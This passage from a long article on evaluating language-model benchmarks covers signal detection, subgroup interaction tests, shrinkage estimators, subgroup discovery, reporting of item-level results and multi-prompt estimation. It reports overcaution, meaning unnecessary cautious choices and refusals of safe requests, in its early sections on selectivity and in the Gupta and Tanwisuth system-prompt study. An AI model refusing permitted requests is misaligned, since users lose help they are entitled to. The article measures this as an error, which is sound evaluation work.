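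Seven answers per version are enough for the averages, since the models were mostly consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of all versions correctly all seven times and never got exactly five or six right. But for a single scenario, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least five of the seven answers change. The number of scenarios is the larger limitation. Listing the conditions changed Claude Opus 4.6's selectivity by +0.027, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.10, so the data don't rule out a gain of several points.

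The human reference score is biased upward because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios and calculate the score. Suppose that 80% of people would choose the expected action in one version of a scenario. That version has a 74% chance of getting at least four ratings out of five that match the expected action, and if it does, the expected agreement among its raters is 89%. With a new group of raters, agreement would be closer to 80%. The raters were also a fixed pool, and they saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had rated before.

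Raters found the questions less natural without the constraint (3.3 out of 5 in the last round, against 4.2 with it). Models may treat an odd question as a trick, which would explain some of the unnecessary caution. But people who read the same questions mostly chose correctly.

### When selectivity is the wrong measure

Psychologists who study human reasoning have found that subtracting one response rate from another can make a change in bias look like a change in reasoning. People accept more arguments as logically valid when they believe the conclusion. For decades, researchers subtracted the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones and concluded that people also reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no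 general effect of believability on the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. The earlier result could come from assuming that a change in bias moves both rates by equal amounts.

They used signal detection theory, in which a person or model weighs the evidence for a response and gives that response if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of case. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold. In the simplest version,

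$$d' = z(p_A) - z(p_R), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(p_A)+z(p_R)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower $c$ means a greater readiness to make the cautious choice.

In the example with the shifted default, selectivity stays at 0.50 but $d'$ rises from 1.37 to 1.77. If only the threshold had moved, raising $p_A$ to 0.95 would have raised $p_R$ to about 0.61, so by $d'$ a $p_R$ of 0.45 is a partial improvement. Selectivity is the better measure if the model either works out a case or falls back on a default, and $d'$ is better if the model weighs graded evidence.

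Nobody has established which account fits language models. The preference for walking that Li and colleagues measured faded gradually with distance, which suggests graded evidence. But when Dong and colleagues asked models whether to use a tool such as a humidifier in rooms that were dry or wet to different degrees, the answers depended on whether the tool would help, and no model said "yes" reliably more often when the benefit was larger. However, the choice of measure doesn't affect the direction of any of the five CORE-100 results in the table of prompts, since $d'$ calculated from the average rates moves the same way as selectivity in each.

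Other studies that separate the two quantities also find that prompts mostly move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how well 13 models refuse unsafe requests while answering safe ones. They varied the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. When they replaced vague instructions with explicit ones that included a rule for uncertain cases, the average criterion for refusing fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Average sensitivity rose from 2.36 to 2.41, not a significant change. These averages correspond to refusing 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. The evidence is thinner for the three most advanced models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. A human rater also agreed with the automated labels on only 69% of the answers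 checked.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias a model's responses reliably moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons, but sensitivity in only 3. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways to make models more resistant to misinformation. For a small Llama model, even an unrelated message moved the criterion by about 0.3 and left the ability to discriminate almost unchanged. Other prompts improved discrimination, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A general instruction to be sceptical raised it by 0.094 for GPT-OSS-20B, and a plain warning raised it by 0.061 for a Gemma model.

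## Breaking results down by subgroup

Paired cases show how a prompt affects two versions of the same question. A tester can see how it affects the other kinds of question in a benchmark by reporting results separately for each subgroup, a practice researchers call disaggregation.

Subgroups are easiest to defend when the tester chooses them before seeing any results. They can be based on a question's topic, the reasoning it requires, its wording, its language or the people who would ask it. Topic is often the simplest choice because many benchmarks come with topic labels. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier breakdown of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. Grouping by the reasoning required usually means someone has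 to label the items, as Li and colleagues did with their five types of hidden requirement.

User groups are harder to study because a benchmark rarely records who would ask a question. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had a small open model predict people's income bracket from census data. A Llama model first rephrased each prompt as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man had written it. Accuracy was 70% for both white groups, 60% for Black women and 75% for Black men. These figures may not hold for real users, because a language model imitated each group's wording. Their table also omits the number of items. The 15-point gap between Black women and Black men would be about one standard error with 20 items per group and about three with 200.

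### Testing whether a prompt works differently in one subgroup

Suppose a tester has a benchmark of 100 medical and 100 legal questions and collects two answers to each question, one with an added prompt and one without it.

| | Items | Recoveries | Regressions | Gain (points) | Standard error | p-value (exact McNemar's test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 100 | 12 | 3 | +9 | 3.8 | 0.035 |
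| Law | 100 | 9 | 4 | +5 | 3.6 | 0.27 |

The gain is statistically significant in medicine but not in law, so the tester might conclude that the prompt works only for medicine. But these two p-values don't test whether the gains differ. For that, the tester needs the gain inside the subgroup minus the gain outside it, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{in}} - \Delta_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{in}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{out}}^2}$$

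With $b$ recoveries and $c$ regressions among $n$ items, the standard error of each gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

(The version used with McNemar's test omits the last term because it assumes no net effect.) Here the interaction is 4 points with a standard error of 5.2, so there is no good evidence that the prompt works better in medicine.

In the earlier example, where a prompt fixed 16 of 20 trap items and broke 16 of the 980 others, the interaction is 81.6 points, about nine times its standard error of 9.0. The normal approximation is rough for subgroups this small, so a tester can check the result by shuffling the subgroup labels among the items many times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

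In medical research, *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* recommends judging a subgroup claim mainly by an interaction test, which checks whether the effect differs between subgroups, rather than by whether the effect is significant within one of them. In *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*, an analysis of a trial in healthy older people, 14 participants aged 85 and over had an ischaemic stroke with aspirin and 24 with a placebo. Their estimated risk was about half as high with aspirin, a difference that was barely significant at the 5% level. But the test of whether aspirin's effect differed between age groups gave a p-value of 0.15, and the researchers discounted the result.

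Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference in gain between a subgroup and the rest of the benchmark, takes much more data than detecting an overall gain of the same size. If the subgroup is half of the benchmark and results vary equally in both halves, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gain, so detecting the interaction takes four times as many items. If the subgroup is 2% of the items, the standard error of the interaction is about seven times that of the overall gain.

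Whether a prompt's effect differs between subgroups can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If a prompt raises accuracy from 50% to 70% in one subgroup and from 90% to 95.5% in another, the gains are 20 and 5.5 percentage points, but the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 2.3 in both. There is therefore an interaction in percentage points but not in odds. Percentage points are better for estimating how many errors the prompt prevents. Odds are often better for investigating whether the prompt works by a different mechanism in each subgroup, because they partly allow for accuracy having less room to rise when it is already near 100%.

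### A test that misses opposite effects

A tester with many small subgroups may prefer to combine them in one test. The standard method is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two conditions within each subgroup and then adds up the results. Let $R_g$ be the number of right answers with the prompt in subgroup $g$, and $E_g$ the number expected if the prompt made no difference. The statistic is

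$$\frac{\left[\sum_g (R_g - E_g)\right]^2}{\sum_g V_g}$$

where $V_g$ is the variance of $R_g$ when the prompt has no effect. The test avoids Simpson's paradox because it compares like with like, and it can detect a small gain that is present in every subgroup but too weak to show in any one of them.

However, the test adds the deviations across subgroups before squaring them. Suppose a prompt raises the number of right answers from 50 to 70 out of 100 in medicine and lowers it from 70 to 50 out of 100 in law. If the prompt had no effect, the expected number would be 60 in both subgroups, so the deviations are +10 and −10 and the statistic is zero. If both subgroups had gained 20 points from the same starting scores, the statistic would have been about 20, which is very strong evidence of an effect. In an interaction test on the original example, the difference between the two changes is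 40 points, or 4.2 standard errors if the answers are independent.

McNemar's test is a special case of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test in which every item is its own subgroup. Both test for a common effect, so opposite changes can cancel, which is why 16 recoveries and 16 regressions also gave a statistic of zero. A tester who suspects cancellation should run a test for differences between subgroups, such as the Breslow–Day test, which is often used alongside the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test and checks whether the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup.

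### Twenty items and twelve star signs

The standard error formula for repeated answers to one item also works for a subgroup of independent items. A score of 50% on 20 items has a standard error of 11 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 280 items.

Small subgroups also tend to be numerous. If a prompt has no effect on any subgroup and a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would prevent most false alarms, but a 20-item subgroup with an expected score of 50% would then have to score about 34 points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

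A well-known warning about subgroup results comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*, reported that 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. This 23% reduction in the odds of death was very unlikely to be due to chance. But when the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard deviation 13) among those born under Gemini or Libra, and to lower them by 28% (standard deviation 5) among everyone else.

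According to Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, the researchers got this result by calculating aspirin's effect for all twelve star signs and combining the least promising ones. The Gemini and Libra patients had 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, while patients with the other ten signs had 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 without. Among Capricorns, aspirin appeared to halve mortality.

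An interaction test alone would not have prevented the mistake. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. But twelve signs form 66 possible pairs, and correcting for that by multiplying the p-value by 66 raises it to about 0.5. A reader who saw only the final comparison would not know to make this correction.

The star-sign result also showed how much aspirin's apparent effect could vary between subgroups by chance. Aspirin appeared to have no effect on deaths among patients with diabetes or among those with a previous heart attack, but these results varied about as much between subgroups as the star-sign result did. The ISIS-2 group rejected both findings, partly because aspirin clearly reduced new heart attacks among patients who had already had one. A tester can make a similar comparison by dividing a benchmark by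 the last digit of each item's number. If the gaps between topics are no larger than the gaps between digits, they are weak evidence that topic matters.

Taking subgroup results at face value has affected patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 study of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had had a transient ischaemic attack (mini-stroke). The US Food and Drug Administration then approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

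Peto suggests that researchers take one subgroup analysis somewhat more seriously if they specified it before the trial and predicted the direction of the difference. For other subgroups, he recommends relying mainly on the overall result. This advice works well when a treatment that helps most people is unlikely to harm the rest, which is often a reasonable assumption about a drug. It applies only partly to prompts, because the same prompt can improve answers to one kind of item and worsen answers to another. Benchmark testers can also check a suspicious subgroup more easily than heart researchers can, since they can write another hundred items of that kind and have the results the same day.

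### Estimating a small subgroup from the others

When more items are not available, a tester can combine a subgroup's own score with a prediction from the other subgroups. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use a method called empirical Bayes:

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + A}\, f_g + \frac{A}{\sigma_g^2 + A}\, z_g$$

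Here $z_g$ is the observed score of subgroup $g$, $f_g$ is the score that a statistical model predicts for it, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of the observed score. $A$ measures how far true scores typically lie from their predictions. The method is "empirical" because it estimates $A$ from the data, by averaging the squared gaps between observed and predicted scores over all subgroups and subtracting the part due to sampling noise. The fewer items a subgroup has, the larger $\sigma_g^2$ is, and the further the estimate moves from the observed score towards the prediction.

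Suppose a model gets 6 of 20 trap items right, or 30%, and the other subgroups predict 85%. The sampling variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105. If true scores typically lie within about 10 points of their predictions, $A$ is 0.10², or 0.01. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.0105}{0.0205} \times 85\% + \frac{0.0100}{0.0205} \times 30\% \approx 58\%$$

The table shows how this estimate depends on the number of items and the spread of true scores around their predictions when the observed score is 30%.

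| Items in the subgroup | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points | Spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 58% | 41% |
| 100 | 55% | 40% | 33% |
| 500 | 38% | 32% | 31% |

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on four small language models and twelve multiple-choice datasets. They repeatedly drew small samples, estimated each subgroup's accuracy, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset. The method's mean squared error averaged 30% lower than that of the subgroup's own score and 20% lower than that of the prediction alone. A 30% reduction in squared error corresponds to a typical error about 16% smaller. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower. On open-ended BIG-bench tasks, where most subgroups were large, the subgroups' own scores were slightly more accurate than the method's estimates.

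### How the method can hide a failure

The method improves average accuracy across subgroups by treating extreme scores as partly luck, which is usually right. But if the model really does get only 30% of trap items right, an estimate of 58% is much less accurate than the plain score, and a tester who investigates subgroups with estimates below 50% will skip this one.

Fogliato and colleagues also removed each group of inputs in turn and found that the predictions depended mostly on which language model was being tested and how confident it was, and hardly at all on the topic. For any one model, the predicted scores were similar across tasks. In practice, the method mainly pulls a subgroup's score towards the model's overall average, even though disaggregation is meant to show how subgroups differ from that average.

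One unusual subgroup also has little influence on $A$. Among 200 subgroups, a gap of 55 points adds only 0.0015 to it. The method therefore estimates the spread mainly from typical subgroups and then applies it to the unusual one. In the example, a simple 95% interval around the estimate runs from 44% to 72%, which excludes a true score of 30%. Fogliato and colleagues use a more robust interval, and most of their intervals contained the true score at least 90% of the time. But this rate is also an average over subgroups, so the misses could be concentrated in the unusual ones.

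The tester can detect this problem before combining the two numbers by dividing the gap between them by its expected size, $\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + A}$. Here the gap is 55 points and its expected size is 14.3, so the ratio is 3.8. If the method's assumptions were correct, a gap this large would occur in about one subgroup in 8,000. Either the model has an unusual weakness or the prediction is wrong for this kind of item, and in both cases the tester should collect more items instead of reporting 58%.

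Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a related method for subgroups defined by several features at once, such as sex, age and race. These intersections quickly become tiny. For two features, SureMap assumes that the true error rate of a subgroup is a sum of four effects (plus an optional starting value):

$$\mu_g = \tau_0 \zeta + \tau_{\text{sex}}\, \zeta_{\text{sex}(g)} + \tau_{\text{age}}\, \zeta_{\text{age}(g)} + \tau_{\text{both}}\, \zeta_g$$

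The first effect is common to all subgroups, the second to everyone of the same sex, and the third to everyone in the same age band, while the fourth is specific to the combination. Each $\zeta$ is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each $\tau$ determines how large that kind of effect tends to be. SureMap then works as follows:

1. Calculate the plain average and its variance for each subgroup.
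2. Choose the values of $\tau$ that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of the final results from the averages and variances alone, so the tester doesn't have to set any data aside.
3. Move each average towards the value that the shared effects predict, by more if the subgroup is small.

The same structure would work for a benchmark divided by topic and language. If a model gets 90% of English medical questions right, 80% of English legal questions and 80% of Swahili medical questions, a tester could use the shared effects alone to estimate a score of about 70% on Swahili legal questions before asking any.

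SureMap can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model. In one experiment, a classifier trained on data from California predicted incomes in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's average error for a typical state was half that of the plain averages, and it did better in 48 of the 50 cases. In the experiment with a large language model (Llama 3 70B, also predicting incomes), SureMap beat the other methods even with data from a single source, with the greatest improvement on small subgroups.

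Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap makes subgroups look more alike than they are, which could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness, so they say testers must look at confidence intervals as well as estimates. They also found that most of the improvement came from the common and single-feature effects. SureMap is therefore most likely to underestimate a failure that occurs only in one combination of features, such as legal questions in Swahili, if that combination has few items.

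Both methods suit a tester who must publish estimates for hundreds of subgroups and wants them to be accurate on average. A tester looking for failures should start with the plain scores and their intervals, since checking a false alarm takes only a few more test items.

### Finding subgroups in the data

All of these methods need someone to define the subgroups first. If nobody does, a good average can hide poor results on a subgroup, a problem that medical imaging researchers call hidden stratification. For example, a system that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays can score well because many of the patients already have a chest drain, which is easy to see. It may do much worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Several methods now search for such subgroups automatically.

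**Clustering by embedding** needs only the text of the items. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into unnamed clusters. Testers often choose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Fogliato and colleagues grouped the items in four datasets this way, then merged the smaller clusters, which makes the estimates more stable but can hide a small failing group. Embeddings tend to capture subject matter more than reasoning, so a car-wash question might end up among ordinary questions about cars.

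Clusters are also useful because a model tends to get similar items right or wrong together. Suppose 20 items are five versions of each of four scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. The variance of the score is then three times as large as it would be if the items were independent, and its standard error is 19 points instead of 11. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use clusters of embeddings in a statistical model that accounts for this dependence. They report mean absolute errors 4% to 73% lower on benchmarks that test resistance to adversarial prompts.

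**Skill trees** have the advantage of producing subgroups with names. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, start from a benchmark and a model's result on each item, and build a tree in four stages:

1. A language model describes the skill that each item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding.
3. K-means divides the items into clusters, then divides each cluster again, until every branch ends in a single item.
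4. A language model names each branch by summarising the skills below it.

EvalTree then looks for branches where accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the tester chooses. It reports a branch only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all of its sufficiently large sub-branches. If a model is weak in algebra only because of abstract algebra, EvalTree reports abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole. On MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

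The significance test still has little power on small branches. With a 60% threshold and a 5% significance level, EvalTree would flag a 20-item branch only if the model got 7 or fewer items right. Large trees can also flag false weaknesses, because Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches tested and leave testers to allow for this when they choose the threshold. Their training experiment is some evidence that the reported weaknesses are real. Training a model on extra problems aimed at its reported weaknesses raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics problems.

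**Model-internal features** come from the model's own processing of an item. Bohacek and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, and another language model gives it a label. The method takes benchmark items and the model's marks on them. It measures how strongly each feature $c$ responds to item $i$, averaged over the words, and calls this $s_{c,i}$. The model's score on the concept is then an average of its marks $m_i$, with more weight on items where the feature is more active:

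$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

The method outputs a score for each concept and a measure of how much the benchmark covers it. When it was applied to a set of ten benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten. The missing concepts included legal ones and ones about the assistant's own instructions and role. The most heavily covered concepts included English Premier League football. A missing concept is not always a fault, since a language model judge rated only 4.9% to 34.5% of the Llama concepts as relevant to any given benchmark.

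The formal definition of a "model gap" is too strict for finding failures. It requires a score below 1%, so a concept on which the model scored 5% would not qualify. Ranking concepts by score, which Bohacek and colleagues also recommend, avoids this problem. But in a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts, some that are active on only a few items will have low scores by chance.

**Harmony**, introduced in *The Flaw of Averages*, summarises how evenly a model performs across the subgroups it finds. The method starts from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs and treats two items as similar if those probabilities are similar. After sorting the items into 2 to 20 clusters, it calculates the accuracy $a_i$ on each cluster and combines it with the cluster's share of the items, $w_i$:

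$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right], \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, $k$ is the number of clusters, and $b$ determines how quickly a cluster's weight falls as its accuracy moves away from $\mu$. The $p_i$ add up to 1. $H$ is 1 if all clusters have the same size and accuracy, and it falls towards 0 if one cluster dominates. *The Flaw of Averages* calculates Harmony for 36 models on 19 benchmarks. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs geography, physics and chemistry. Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families.

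Harmony can show that an average is unrepresentative, but it is also a summary and can hide a failure in a small subgroup. Suppose a model has 91.7% accuracy on each of four equal clusters and 5% on a fifth cluster of trap items, which make up 2% of the benchmark. Harmony is 0.86. It would be 0.91 if accuracy on the fifth cluster matched the others, so a nearly total failure on the trap items lowers Harmony by only 0.05.

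### Why a discovered subgroup needs new items

A search for the worst subgroup will find one even when the differences between subgroups are due to chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly, and a tester divides a thousand items at random into 50 groups of 20. There is an 89% chance that at least one group scores 75% or lower, and a 43% chance that at least one scores 70% or lower. A language model asked to describe the worst group would probably find something its items have in common, even though they were grouped at random.

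As with single items, the remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another, but here the tester has to split the items instead of the repeated answers. If a search has collected 20 questions that a model always gets wrong, the model will get them wrong again when retested. This confirms that the model fails on those 20 questions, but not that the group's description, such as "questions where an object must be at the destination", predicts failure on other questions. To test the description, the tester needs items that were not used in the search.

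To test EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues use one set of items to produce descriptions of the evaluated model's weaknesses. A language model then picks out the items in a separate test set that match each description, and the researchers measure the evaluated model's accuracy on those items.

Splitting the data in half makes small subgroups smaller. If only 20 of 1,000 items are traps, each half will contain about ten, and a score of 50% on ten items has a standard error of 16 points. Searching the whole benchmark and then writing new items that match the subgroup's description is usually better. The new items should preferably be paired cases, so that a shifted default doesn't look like an improvement. Li and colleagues confirmed the weakness on car-wash questions in much the same way when they wrote CORE-100.

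A tester can confirm a large failure with few new items. Suppose the tester writes 20 independent items and considers the failure confirmed if the model gets 14 or fewer right. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on such items would meet this criterion 98% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would meet it only about 1% of the time.

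## What to report beside the average

For some decisions, the average is the right number to use. Let $u_i$ be the share of a user's questions that are like item $i$, and $k_i$ the cost of a wrong answer to such a question. The user's expected loss per question is

$$L = \sum_i u_i\,k_i\,(1-p_i)$$

If the user's questions have the same mix as the benchmark's and every error causes the same loss $k$, the expected loss reduces to $k(1-S)$, where $S$ is the aggregate score. The model with the higher score then has the lower expected loss, however its errors are distributed. The average also has less random error than the score on a small subgroup, and a tester who always reports it can't pick out only the most flattering results.

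A single number per model also explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each of 179 models one capability rating and predicts its score on a benchmark from that rating and two properties of the benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation ($R^2$). This somewhat overstates how well the ratings predict scores, since they were derived from those same scores.

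### Weighting errors by use and cost

Real use seldom meets both conditions. In one version of the 1,000-item example, a prompt fixes 16 of the 20 trap items and breaks 16 of the 980 others, so the score stays at 90.0%. The table shows the expected loss per 1,000 questions under different assumptions about use, counting an ordinary error as a loss of 1.

| Assumption | Loss without the prompt | Loss with the prompt |
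|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the benchmark, equal costs | 100 | 100 |
| Trap items are 10% of use | 169 | 104 |
| Trap items are 0.5% of use | 87 | 99 |
| An error on a trap item costs 50 | 1,031 | 247 |
| The 16 broken items are about medicine doses, and an error on one costs 50 | 100 | 884 |

The prompt looks useless on the benchmark, but depending on the user, it cuts the loss by three quarters or makes it almost nine times as large. Traps make up 2% of the benchmark's questions, and at that share the prompt's benefits and harms cancel out. If all errors are equally bad, the prompt therefore helps users whose questions include more than 2% traps and harms those whose questions include fewer.

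Reweighting also amplifies the noise from a small subgroup. If traps are 10% of use, the prompt raises accuracy by 6.5 points with a standard error of about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the unweighted change. Most of the larger error comes from 20 items. The share of traps is uncertain too, although a company could estimate its own by labelling a few hundred of its users' questions.

### A short report of the example

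A tester can fit the main results into six lines. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | 90.0% | 90.0% (change of 0.0 ± 1.1 points) | Which prompt to use if the user's questions match the benchmark |
| Recoveries | | 16 | Whether the prompt fixes anything worth keeping |
| Regressions | | 16 | Whether switching would harm current users, and which answers to read first |
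| 20 trap items | 5% (1–24%) | 85% (64–95%) | Whether to use the prompt for this kind of question |
| 980 other items | 91.7% (90–93%) | 90.1% (88–92%) | Whether to use the prompt for everything else |
| Worst subgroup | Trap items, 5% | Trap items, 85% | Which questions still need a human check |

Based on the two subgroup lines, a developer who can reliably recognise trap questions could add the prompt only to those, which would give 916 right answers instead of 900. The worst-subgroup line covers only subgroups that someone has defined, so a tester would find a cluster of broken dose questions only by reading the regressions. A tester with repeated answers could also report a worst-tail measure and the number of results that change when the old prompt runs twice.

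Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, proposes a similar report for compressed models, whose developers often claim that they perform as well as the originals. The developer should declare in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, test for equivalence within that margin, report churn beside the net change, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the result on every item. For a margin $m$ and a share $d$ of items whose results differ, the number of items required for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence is

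$$n = \left(\frac{2.487}{m}\right)^2 d$$

if the true difference is zero. Singh compared two compressed versions of a Qwen model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart but 17.66% of the results differed, so a margin of 2 points would require 2,730 problems.

A prompt passes the equivalence test if the 90% confidence interval for the change in the average lies inside the margin. In the trap example, that interval is 0.0 ± 0.9 points, so the prompt would pass even with a margin of 1 point, although it changed the result on 80% of the trap items. The test covers only the average, so the report also needs the churn.

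### Who publishes item-level results

Readers need the result on every item to reweight a score or count regressions. In the revised version of their position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish the items, the test conditions, the model's responses and the score on each item alongside the aggregate, wherever this is legal and ethical. Their archive, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. It records both the original question and the text the model received, so researchers can tell prompt conditions apart.

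The researchers used such data to analyse one simple reasoning test. A typical item states which animals fear which, says that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the 1,000 items by which models got them right, they found three clusters that largely matched the correct answers, such as "wolf" or "mouse". A model's score therefore depended on which animal it tended to name as well as on deduction.

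Few developers of compressed models release data of this kind. Singh audited 16 claims of equivalence in research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. None came with a margin declared in advance or with item-level results for the tasks it relied on, although three had item-level results for other tasks. The sample is small and is weak evidence of what the largest laboratories publish for new models. Researchers who favour item-level analysis don't always release their data either. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* recommends tracing unusual patterns back to individual responses, but its processed response data are not public.

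Shared formats are making evaluation results easier to publish. Every Eval Ever, a common format and repository for these results, launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors can automatically convert results from three widely used testing programs. They can add a model's output on each prompt, but they can also leave fields blank, so a record may still contain only an average.

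Government bodies have so far given advice rather than set requirements. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to identify the components of an ability and measure them separately, which supports reporting subgroup results. Its guide does not cover how to interpret results.

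The missing data already limit what researchers can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses average scores because item-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. It can detect that Claude models do better than their overall rating predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, but it can't detect a weakness within either benchmark. If the 1,000-item benchmark were one of its sources, the model would get the same rating with and without the prompt, because the input would be 90.0% both times. Users can give more weight only to a whole benchmark, not to the trap items inside it.

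Publishing a model's responses along with its scores lets others check the scoring. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same model output raised the GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### The cost of repeated answers

Xu and Wu's comparison of three models took 135,000 calls. Many testers can't afford this, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to balance statistical power against their budget.

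But most of the short report requires no extra testing. It uses one answer per item under each prompt, the same 2,000 answers that a tester needs to compare the two averages. Jiang and colleagues point out that every benchmark run produces item-level results, which researchers routinely discard after calculating the score. Keeping them can save money, because testers can then pair results item by item, which Singh estimates reduces the number of items needed to confirm equivalence by a factor of about four.

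Repeated answers take more calls, but a tester can collect them for selected items only. In the example, 50 fresh answers under each prompt to the 32 changed items and the four unchanged trap items would take 3,600 calls, compared with 100,000 for the whole benchmark. But this only rechecks changes that a single answer revealed, and single answers missed about half of the reliable changes in Xu and Wu's data.

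### Estimating scores across many prompts

Testing many prompts is expensive for the same reason. A hundred prompt templates on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU would take 1.4 million answers per model. In 2024, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the templates from a small sample of those answers:

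1. Choose combinations of template and question so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. Collect and mark the answers.
3. Fit a statistical model that gives each template $c$ a strength $\theta_c$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$.
4. Use the model to predict the missing results, then combine them with the observed ones to estimate each template's score.

The statistical model is

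$$p_i(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_c-\beta_i)}}$$

More elaborate versions also use features of the templates, such as their wording, to improve the estimates. The output is the distribution of scores over the templates. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated this distribution accurately with about as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full.

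The researchers also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, each model's scores varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was around 10 points for most models. The gap is large partly because the range of 100 scores is wide even when most are close together. If the scores follow a normal curve, a 10-point range implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, or five questions in a subject of average size.

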